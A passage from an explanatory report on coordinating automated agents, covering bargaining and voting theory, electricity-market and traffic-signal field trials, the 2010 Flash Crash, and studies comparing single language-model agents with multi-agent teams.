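The assumption about shorter lists is the most disputed. Suppose the second party can't use more than 45 units. Nash's solution stays at 55 and 45, because that deal is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced this assumption, and their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The first party could have gained at most 70 and the second 35. Each gains two-thirds of its maximum, so the final shares are about 67 and 33. Two agents that both aim for a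 "fair" bargain can therefore disagree about what it is.

Fallbacks strongly affect the outcome under either solution. If the first party finds an alternative worth 40 instead of 20, its share under Nash's solution rises from 55 to 65. The party gains just as much if it falsely claims to have that alternative and the other side believes it.

### Why some good trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, dropped the assumption that the two sides know each other's preferences. A seller owns an object, and a buyer may want it. Each knows what it is worth to them but has only probabilities for its worth to the other. If the ranges of possible values overlap and every value in them is possible, no mechanism can do all of the following:

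- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
- make honesty an equilibrium, so that neither side gains by lying if the other is honest;
- leave neither side expecting a loss, whatever its own value;
- work without money from outside.

Suppose the object is worth 30 to the seller and 70 to the buyer. Under VCG payments, the buyer would pay only the seller's 30, so they would have no reason to bid low, and the seller would receive the buyer's full 70, so they would have no reason to ask for more than 30. Someone else would have to supply the missing 40, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

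More elaborate bargaining doesn't help. For any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their true values and make their equilibrium moves for them, with the same result. This is the revelation principle, and it means the theorem also applies to a hundred rounds of messages between language-model agents, provided that each side can walk away and each agent does the best it can for its principal.

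Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how much the parties must lose when both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best feasible mechanism transfers the object only if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. The gap *d* between the values has density 1 − *d*, so the average gains are:

*All worthwhile trades: ∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6*

*Trades with a gap of at least 1/4: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64*

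The mechanism therefore achieves 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. The 44% of worthwhile trades it misses are those with the smallest gains.

A simple procedure does this well. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. In equilibrium, a seller with value *v* asks for 2*v*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so most sellers ask for more than the object is worth to them and most buyers offer less.

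The theorem does not apply in every case. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. A subsidy from an outside party can also make worthwhile trades happen, and trading several things at once sometimes helps. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that an owner of two different assets that can substitute for each other may be willing to sell one and keep the other, which makes it cheaper to get the owner to take part.

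### Voting

Payments are unsuitable for some decisions, such as which emergency plan a city should follow. The parties can vote instead, but voters may also have a reason to lie. Suppose each of the four parties votes for plan A, B or C. The plan with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the hospital's choice. The hospital votes for A, and the cold store and the depot vote for B. The housing block prefers C, then A, then B. If it votes honestly for C, B wins with two votes. It can get A, which it prefers to B, by voting for A and creating a tie.

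The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no voting rule can remove this problem in general. Any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance is open to manipulation, lets one voter dictate the result, or allows at most two possible outcomes. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a broader result about games, so other procedures have the same problem.

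*Strategyproof Mechanisms* gives a proof for two voters and three options. Applied to the hospital and the depot, the proof starts by assuming a rule under which neither can gain by lying and any of the three plans can win.

1. If both rank the same plan first, it must win. Otherwise one of them could gain by switching to a ballot that helps that plan to win.
2. Let the hospital rank the plans B, C, A and the depot C, B, A. Plan A can't win, because the hospital could then copy the depot's ballot and get C. So the rule has to pick B or C. Say it picks B.
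3. Now let the hospital rank them A, B, C and the depot C, A, B. Plan B can't win, because the depot could put A first and get A. Plan C can't win either. If it did, it would have to keep winning when the hospital switched to B, C, A, or else the hospital would have gained by lying. It would also have to keep winning when the depot switched to C, B, A, since the depot could otherwise go back to its old ballot and get its favourite. But step 2 gave that case to B. So A wins.

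The hospital has now got its way twice. The same reasoning applies to the remaining conflicts, so the hospital is a dictator. If the rule had picked C in step 2, the depot would be the dictator.

The theorem does not establish how often manipulation happens. In the example, the housing block's agent needed to know roughly how the others would vote to manipulate the result. For some narrower problems, there are voting rules under which no voter gains by misrepresenting its preferences. Majority voting between two options is one. Another is choosing the middle proposal when the options lie on a line and each voter prefers those closer to its favourite. If five agents propose power reserves of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 units, the middle proposal is 20, and the agent that wants 30 can't raise it by asking for 100.

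Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can impose a plan that all but one of the parties dislike. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that, with three or more options, any rule that is safe from manipulation and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other must amount to this random draw. Some voters' ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others.

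### When needs shift during the decision

These results assume that values stay the same until the decision is made. Roughgarden and Tardos suggest that drivers are most likely to reach an equilibrium if they make the same trip every day. If a flood closes a road at eight in the morning, drivers may still be switching routes at nine, and the 4/3 bound doesn't apply to them.

On the power line, much depends on who already owns what. Suppose the operator sells both hours in advance, using the first hour's values, so that the hospital and the cold store own the two blocks for the second hour. When the depot's value rises to 70, it would make sense for the cold store, whose value is 60, to sell. But suppose each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both name a price. The cold store asks for 65 and the depot offers 55, so they don't trade. They wouldn't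 trade under the best mechanism that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for this case either, because it requires a gap between their values of at least a quarter of the range, and the gap is only 10.

A fresh VCG auction every hour avoids this problem, since nobody owns the second hour's blocks beforehand. It works less well if one hour's power is useful only together with the next. If the cold store's food spoils unless it is cooled for both hours, the cold store can't value the first hour without guessing whether it will win the second. It could pay 30 for the first block, lose the second, and have the food spoil anyway. Honest bidding may also stop being optimal over a series of auctions, because an agent can bid falsely in one to mislead its rivals in the next. A compromise between hourly auctions and advance sales is to sell blocks in advance but let their owners withdraw for a penalty,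 as in the contracts that Sandholm and Lesser studied.

### When agents know their principals' wishes only roughly

An agent can bid honestly and still be wrong about what its principal wants. Small errors often do no harm in a VCG auction. In the second hour, the depot's agent wins a block for 60 whether it thinks the block is worth 65 or 85. If it thinks the block is worth 55, the cold store wins and the total value drops from 160 to 150. In general, if every agent's estimate is within 5 of the truth, giving a block to the wrong party lowers the total value by at most 10. An agent that is unsure whether a block is worth 50 or 90 should bid the average of its estimates, as long as its principal does not mind the risk.

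Large errors cost the principal more. If the landlord's agent mistakenly bids 95 in the second hour, it pays 70 for a block worth 30. In bargaining, even a modest error about the fallback changes the result. An agent that believes its principal's fallback is 10 when it is actually 20 will settle for 50 units instead of 55 under Nash's solution. If it believes the fallback is 95, it will find no acceptable deal, and its principal will get only the actual fallback of 20.

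An agent can honestly report what it believes its principal wants and still be wrong. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did in comparable tests of two matching rules. That result doesn't show whether an agent has understood its principal correctly.

Agents may also learn about their own principals' needs from other agents' bids. If the cold store and the depot are both guessing how long the heatwave will last, a high bid from one may mean it has a better forecast, in which case the other should revise its estimate. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy in such cases, because the VCG argument assumes that each bidder's value depends only on its own information.

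## Field trials: power, traffic and trading before language models

Engineers put simple agents in charge of real equipment well before language models existed. Each agent followed fixed formulas and could do only one or two things, such as bid for five minutes of electricity or turn a traffic light green. Several of these trials still had to satisfy many owners at once while supply and demand kept changing.

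### The Olympic Peninsula trial

In 2006 and 2007, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran an electricity market for household appliances on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula. Planners expected that the area's transmission lines might not carry enough power in extremely cold winters. *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control* (Chassin and Kiesling, 2008) describes the project as the first test of a double auction in retail electricity.

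*Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes a project that included thermostats and water heaters in 112 homes, five municipal water pumps, an office building, two diesel generators and a small gas turbine. This equipment was scattered over a wide area, so the project treated it as if it were all on one power line and set that line's limit at 1,500 kilowatts in summer, 500 in autumn and 750 in winter. The project also added some simulated generators.

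Residents on the market contract chose a preferred temperature and a comfort setting, such as "balanced comfort" or "maximum economy". Every five minutes, the thermostat's agent turned these choices into a bid. For cooling, the formula was:

*bid = P + k × σ × (T − T₀) / (Tₘ − T₀)*

*P* is the average price over the past 24 hours and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the price varied. *T* is the temperature in the house, *T₀* is the preferred temperature and *Tₘ* is the highest temperature that the comfort setting allows. The comfort setting also fixes *k*, a number from 1 to 3 that sets how strongly the bid responds to temperature. For heating, the bid rises as the house gets colder.

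Suppose the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour and *σ* is $25. A resident prefers 72°F and has chosen "balanced comfort", which allows 5 degrees more and sets *k* to 2. If the house is at 74°F, the agent bids 75 + 2 × 25 × 2/5 = $95. It then uses the market price to adjust the thermostat. At a price of $85 the target becomes 73°F, so the air conditioner runs. At $105 the target becomes 75°F, so it stays off.

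The pumps' agents used the same formula, with the reservoir's water level in place of the temperature. Water heaters had no temperature reading to base a bid on, so they switched off at random, with a probability that rose with the price.

A central computer collected the bids and set one price for everyone. Demand from appliances that the project did not control, such as fridges and lights, counted as a bid of $9,999, so it was met first. The supply consisted of power from the line, up to its limit, at roughly the regional wholesale price, and additional power from generators at their running cost. When demand exceeded the line's limit, the price rose until enough low bidders dropped out or a generator started. In more than 100,000 rounds, the market failed to match supply and demand only once, when the line carried 520 kilowatts for five minutes, above its limit of 500.

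The formula avoided two of the problems that theorists have found in auctions. A bid depended on how uncomfortable the house was by its owner's standard, not directly on the owner's wealth, although poorer households may have chosen cheaper settings. The agents also could not bid strategically, because the project wrote the formula for all of them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a market in which each party brings its own agent.

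### Peaks and bills

Hammerstrom and colleagues estimated that the market cut peak demand by about 5% when the line's limit was 750 kilowatts and by up to 20% when it was 500. Peak flow through the line fell by more, an average of 19% and 30% respectively, because local generators supplied some of the power. These reductions are relative to what the equipment would have used at the average price, as estimated from the agents' bids.

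PNNL's headline figure is a 15% cut in peak demand "over the course of the year", with cuts of up to 50% for as long as three days. But for nearly half the year the line had spare capacity, so there was no peak to manage. Peak demand in that period was about 5% higher than the estimate, and Hammerstrom and colleagues could not explain why. The market also worked less well in a very cold week in December, when few homes were warm enough to go without heating.

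To study bills, the project divided the homes into four groups. One paid a fixed price. Another paid time-of-use prices, which were higher at set hours of the day and known in advance. A third paid the five-minute market price, and a control group had the equipment but no experimental price. Chassin and Kiesling report these results:

| Group | Homes at the start | Average price, cents per kWh | Average use, kW | Saving compared with the control group |
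|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | none | 2.12 | none |
| Fixed price | 30 | 8.1 | 1.79 | 2% |
| Time of use | 31 | 6.3 | 1.42 | 30% |
| Market price | 30 | 4.9 | 2.10 | 27% |

Time-of-use prices saved households slightly more than the market did, and they need no auction. The homes that paid them also used the least energy. Hammerstrom and colleagues found that peak use during the busiest morning and evening hours of late autumn would have been lowest if every home had been on the time-of-use contract. The market's advantage is that it can react to an unexpected shortage. A time-of-use price stays the same when a generator fails, unless the utility declares a special emergency price, which in this project required a day's notice.

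The groups may have differed from the start, which makes their results harder to compare. The project chose the control group at random but took the other households' preferences into account. Most households asked for the market contract, which the project had told them would probably pay best. The savings came from cash accounts that the project set up, while everyone kept paying their usual electricity bill. Because communication was patchy, the project received only 55% to 80% of the expected data, depending on the group.

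### Real bills in Ohio

The utility AEP Ohio tested a similar market in the summer of 2013, this time billing households under a tariff approved by the state regulator. *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014) reports that customers were guaranteed to pay no more over a year than they would have under the flat rate. The market controlled only air conditioners. *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis* (Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues, 2014) compared 192 participating homes with 272 others that had similar patterns of electricity use.

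The participants' bills were about 5% lower than the comparison group's, although they used slightly more energy. Much of the saving came from payments for cutting back when the line was congested. The operator created this congestion on purpose in 96 experiments by setting the line's limit below the current load. Only 4% of households overrode their thermostats during the two-hour experiments, but 10% did during the four-hour ones.

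AEP Ohio's rules returned the extra revenue from congestion to the customers, so the utility could not profit by understating the line's capacity.

As a side effect, the experiments' artificial price spikes increased *σ*, which made thermostats less sensitive to ordinary price changes for the next 24 hours. In the earlier example, a price $20 above average raises the target temperature by 2 degrees when *σ* is $25, but by only half a degree if spikes have pushed *σ* to $100.

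Only about 200 of the roughly 2,000 homes on the four lines took part, too few to measure the trial's effect on the network's peaks, so Widergren and colleagues used simulations. With 35% of homes taking part, the simulated load fell by about 5% during a three-and-a-half-hour system-wide peak and by nearly 8% during a two-hour peak on a single line.

### Eleven utilities in five states

The Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration was much larger. It cost $179 million and, by PNNL's count, involved more than 60,000 metered customers. The project divided the region's grid into 27 nodes: 14 transmission zones and 13 sites belonging to utilities and a university (Battelle, *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project Technology Performance Report*, 2015). Two years of data collection ended in August 2014.

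Every five minutes, without any auction, each node sent its neighbours the local cost of delivered power and a forecast of how much energy it would exchange with them, both immediately and over the next several days. The project's director, Ron Melton, explained why the forecasts were needed in Greentech Media's *Results From the World’s Biggest Transactive Energy Test*. About 50 megawatts of equipment could respond to the signals, enough to disturb the grid if it all reacted at once. For example, if thousands of water heaters switch off because power is expensive, the price may fall and bring them all back on together. The nodes were therefore meant to keep revising their forecasts until costs and planned demand stabilised.

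The project could directly observe whether the signals worked. They were available 99.98% of the time in early 2014, according to PNNL, and the wind forecasts were accurate. When the region's nuclear plant shut down unexpectedly, the cost signal jumped in the zone around it and rose by a smaller amount farther away, as it should have. Battelle judged that about half of the system's components performed well.

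It was much harder to establish whether the equipment responded properly. Battelle found that the times when utilities reported a response matched poorly with the times when the system had called for one. Many utilities had promised customers no more than a set number of interruptions per month, so the equipment could not respond once it had reached the limit. To estimate the effect of each response, analysts had to model what demand would have been without it. But much of the data was unusable, and meters that recorded only once an hour could easily miss a 15-minute event. Melton said in Xconomy's *Northwest Smart Grid Demo Shows Promise, Need for Better Data* that data quality was a problem for the technology in general.

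The project's best-known result, an 8% cut in the region's peak demand, comes from an IBM simulation in which 30% of demand responded. The real system could not have shown such an effect, because it was too small and had no influence on which power stations ran. The regional operator did not use the cost signals for its own decisions, so the project switched the system off when the research ended.

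### Traffic lights in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, puts an agent at each road junction. Its first field trial began in 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*.

1. **Detect.** Sensors count approaching vehicles, and the agent groups them into queues and platoons.
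2. **Schedule.** The agent treats each group as a job and looks for the order that minimises total delay, subject to limits on how long a light can stay green.
3. **Share.** It sends the expected departures to the next junctions, whose agents add them to their own forecasts.
4. **Repeat.** It carries out the start of the schedule and then makes a new one within seconds.

Suppose the light is green for the main road, where two cars will arrive in 10 seconds and take 4 seconds to cross. Ten cars are already waiting on the side road and need 20 seconds, and changing the lights takes 5 seconds. If the main road goes first, the ten cars wait 19 seconds each, or 190 seconds in total. If the side road goes first, the ten cars wait 5 seconds each and the two cars wait 20 seconds each, or 90 seconds in total. The agent therefore changes the lights at once.

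The researchers drove a set of routes through the area, first with the old timing plans and then with Surtrac. Travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40%. The researchers were testing a system they had developed, and they had no similar district as a control, so other changes in traffic may have affected the result.

Surtrac's agents all belonged to one system and minimised the same quantity. Drivers had different destinations, but no agents represented them and they could not overstate the urgency of their trips. The trial is therefore evidence about coordination among agents with a shared goal. It does not show how junctions would behave if, say, a bus company and a delivery firm each controlled some of them.

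### The Flash Crash

Automated traders, by contrast, have rival owners. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. The market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

According to the regulators, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

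The flaw was assuming that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the rule means selling 2,700, even though no new buyers have appeared. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

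At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's safety system paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, which many traders had stopped trading. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The exchange's owner, CME, disputed the emphasis on the selling program and pointed out that more than half of the program's sales came while the price was rising again. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, called spoofing, the following year. Some economists doubt that the orders could have had such a large effect. *The Flash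 Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, no agent had to malfunction for the crash to happen, because programs that had worked on ordinary days produced it together when one seller was unusually large.

### Conditions behind the successes

The Olympic Peninsula, Ohio and Pittsburgh trials had three things in common. The agents could take only a few harmless actions, within limits on temperature or waiting time. They acted on a common price or a shared traffic forecast, which they updated every few seconds or minutes. In each trial, a single organisation set the rules and supplied the agents. The Pacific Northwest project differed on this last point because each utility decided for itself when its equipment could respond.

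The E-Mini market also had simple actions, a common price and one rule-setter, the exchange, so these conditions are not enough. The differences that seem to matter most are that rival firms wrote the trading agents and that the agents' reactions reinforced one another. On a power line, a high price makes thermostats cut their power use, which brings the price back down. In the crash, selling increased trading volume, which led to more selling. Power systems can also have unstable feedback if enough devices react to the same signal without adjusting for one another, as with the water heaters that might all switch back on together.

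### Where the schemes stand now

Large-scale versions of the household auction still exist mainly as simulations. PNNL modelled one for Texas in 2022 and scaled the results up to the whole country. pv magazine's *Real time pricing that balances renewables could save 33 billion per year* (2022) reports an estimated saving of $33 billion a year.

Commercial schemes have adopted fast-changing prices more readily than they have adopted local auctions. Australia's wholesale market has settled every five minutes since 2021, and the retailer Amber Electric passes those prices on to households and can run their batteries automatically. In October 2025, Europe's main day-ahead electricity market moved from hourly to 15-minute prices. Home software can respond to such prices, but it usually does not bid for capacity on the local power line the way the thermostats on the Olympic Peninsula did. In 2020,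 US regulators ordered regional wholesale markets to admit groups of small devices, and some grid operators do not plan to comply fully until the late 2020s.

Surtrac became a commercial product, and the traffic technology company Miovision acquired it in 2022. US stock exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price moves too far from its recent average, under a rule regulators introduced after the Flash Crash. The rule limits the damage automated traders can do together, without anyone having to predict how their programs will interact.

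## Experiments: dividing the work

Several language-model agents can work on different parts of a task at once and check one another's results, but they also spend effort on messages, and none of them sees all of the work. A group does better than a single agent when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Researchers have mostly measured this with agents that share a goal, so their experiments don't test what happens when agents mislead one another.

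### One agent against a team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with the four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most teams had three working agents. In all, they tested 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark.

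| Task | Single agent's success rate | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
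| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% for financial research means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent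 to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless because looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per trial. Other figures in their paper don't fit this well. Their settings allow a single agent at most 10 steps, but allow three debating agents up to 27 and the workers in a centralised team up to 45. Single agents and centralised teams also had almost the same success rates, at 46.6% and 46.3%, but single agents achieved about three times as much success per token. The teams therefore probably used more computing power, which strengthens the evidence where they did worse than single agents and weakens it where they did better.

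### Long tasks and lost details

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical argument for using one agent when computing power is held equal. A message between agents can lose information about the task but can't add any, so one agent that sees everything should do at least as well as a team that works from summaries. In their tests on questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams when both used the same number of tokens for reasoning.

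The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, the text it has in front of it. Models usually get worse as the context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against the details that disappear when one agent hands over to the next. They use the example of an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The risk of an error at each step depends on the number of tokens in the context, *c*:

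*loss per step = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c*

The chance of finishing without an error is *e* to the power of minus the total loss. The agent starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and each transaction adds 400. Over 20 transactions, a single agent's losses add up to 0.56, so it finishes without an error 57% of the time. If four agents check five transactions each, and each of the last three starts from a 300-token summary, their losses are 0.28 for the checking and 0.02 for each handover. The total is 0.34, so they finish without an error 71% of the time. With only ten transactions, the two approaches do almost equally well, at 84% for one agent and 85% for two.

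Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration. They then measured both kinds of loss for one model on a real ledger task and calculated that splitting the work should become worthwhile at about ten transactions. As predicted, teams of five-step agents won with 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They didn't test fewer than 20, so the exact crossover is unconfirmed.

A single agent can get much of the same benefit by replacing the finished work in its context with a summary, which Anchan and Sen describe as splitting a task without a second agent. Long tasks are therefore a better reason to clear the context than to use several agents. The division of labour also matters. In an experiment they cite, one designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on one long task from 57.0 to 96.5, while teams designed automatically failed at it.

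### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the cost of coordination stays the same. The figure comes from an equation they fitted to their results, in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

*0.040 − 0.236 × P*

Here *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%.

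That figure is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could be negative. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that passed the correction is the one for the single agent's success rate by itself, which shows only that tasks easy for one agent also tend to be easy for a team.

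Individual results are also mixed. Decentralised teams gained a little on the office tasks even though single agents were well above the threshold, and centralised teams lost on the command-line tasks even though single agents were well below it. However, the threshold was correct for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. It gives a reasonable first guess, but a trial on the actual task would be better evidence.

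### Error amplification and unexplained variation

Another much-quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the agents' logs, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused. They also measured the share of tasks that failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. In the fitted equation, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. An orchestrator that checks results probably catches some mistakes, but the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 greatly exaggerates the difference users would notice.

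The full equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates (*R²* = 0.373) among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an *R²* of 0.360. Adding the arrangement's overhead, message density, error amplification and other details raises this by just 0.013.

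Some of the unexplained variation is chance. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their results have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The equation also has no term for how easily a task splits into parts. Kim and colleagues rated the financial and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet teams did much better on one and much worse on the other.

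The equation is more useful for ranking arrangements than for predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks used to fit it. Kim and colleagues also tested it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time.

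### Fixed order, free roles

In all of these teams, the designer decides how the agents work together. Dochkina tested how much of this the agents could decide for themselves, using four main protocols:

- **Coordinator.** One agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work at the same time.
- **Sequential.** The agents act one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then chooses a role or decides to sit out.
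- **Broadcast.** All the agents announce the roles they intend to take. They read one another's announcements, and then all make their final choices at once.
- **Shared.** Each agent can read a record of who did what in earlier tasks. All of them then choose roles and work at the same time, without seeing what the others are doing on the current task.

Suppose the power line's operator asks four of its own agents for a heatwave plan. Under the Sequential protocol, the first might forecast demand, the second use the forecast to draft the order in which to cut power, the third check the draft against the law, and the fourth find nothing missing and sit out. Under the Shared protocol, two agents might forecast demand while none checks the plan against the law.

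Another language model marked each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the marks divided by 16, so it can range from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

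The two headline results come from different tests. Sequential beat Shared by 44% in the smaller test and Coordinator by 14% in the larger one, which used a better model and a different mix of tasks. In the larger test, the average mark was about 3.5 out of 4 for Sequential and 3.1 for Coordinator. Sequential also beat Coordinator by about 12% with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina attributes the result to a combination of light structure and free choice of roles. But under the Sequential protocol, later agents also see their teammates' finished work, which no agent sees under Coordinator. Separating the value of choosing a role from the value of seeing finished work would require a test in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the agents then work in order, each reading what came before. The protocol comparison also doesn't include a single agent, so it can't show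 whether 16 agents in a row do better than one agent that revises its own draft.

A smaller experiment with eight agents tested free roles more directly. Compared with fixed roles, letting agents choose their own raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 3.5% and lowered the weaker GLM-5's by 9.6%. Dochkina concludes that only models above some level of ability benefit from organising themselves, though two models are too few to locate that level. One sign of this ability is knowing when to sit out, which Claude's agents did 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's 0.8%. GLM-5 did benefit from the Sequential protocol, in which agents also choose their own roles. This suggests that seeing finished work can make up for a poor choice of role.

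### Judges, rankings and 256 agents

A language model scored the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may score longer answers higher, which would favour a protocol in which each agent adds to a growing body of work. The judge also changed during the study, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although it stayed the same within each series of tests. All the tasks were synthetic, and no human marked the answers.

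Model rankings changed from one set-up to another. In a test with 32 agents in fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689, far behind DeepSeek's 0.978. With 16 agents under the Sequential protocol, Claude scored 0.875 and DeepSeek 0.829. Dochkina takes this as evidence that strong models do better when they are free to organise themselves. But the number of agents and the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show that freedom was the reason.

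Dochkina also ran groups of 64 to 256 agents. Average quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, with no significant difference between the group sizes (*p* = 0.61). These runs used the easiest tasks, such as reviewing the security of one piece of software in three to five steps. The scores were already close to the maximum, and about 45% of the 256 agents sat out. The larger group cost 4.6 times as much. The result shows that adding agents need not lower quality on an easy task, but it gives no reason to use a large group.

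Quality fell sharply on the hardest tasks, which describe stakeholders with conflicting interests, such as a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director who disagree about resources. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.614 on these tasks, compared with 0.948 on complicated projects without such a conflict. Even on the hardest tasks, the agents all worked for the same organisation, and the conflict was part of the task description.

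### How far the studies disagree about central control

Kim and colleagues recommend centralised teams for tasks like financial research, while Dochkina found that a central coordinator did worse than agents working in order. Central control works differently in the two studies. Kim's orchestrator works with the other agents for up to five rounds, checking and combining their results. Dochkina's coordinator assigns roles once, before there is any work to check. Kim and colleagues did not test anything like the Sequential protocol.

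Their own results also give little support to central control in general. Averaged over the tasks, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time and centralised teams 46.3%. Agents in both arrangements can respond to one another's work, either directly or through the orchestrator. Independent teams, whose agents can't, succeeded only 37.0% of the time. Dochkina's Shared protocol, in which agents can't see one another's current work, also came last. Both studies are compatible with the view that access to teammates' results matters more than who is in charge.

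Researchers still disagree about large groups. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents and estimated that the number of reasoning turns grows as roughly the 1.7th power of the group's size, so doubling the group more than triples the turns. They expect that in groups of more than three or four agents, each agent's share of a fixed budget will be too small for good reasoning. Dochkina's groups avoided this partly because many agents did not participate and partly because their budgets could grow. Neither study tested a large group on a difficult task with a fixed budget.

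### Searching for software flaws

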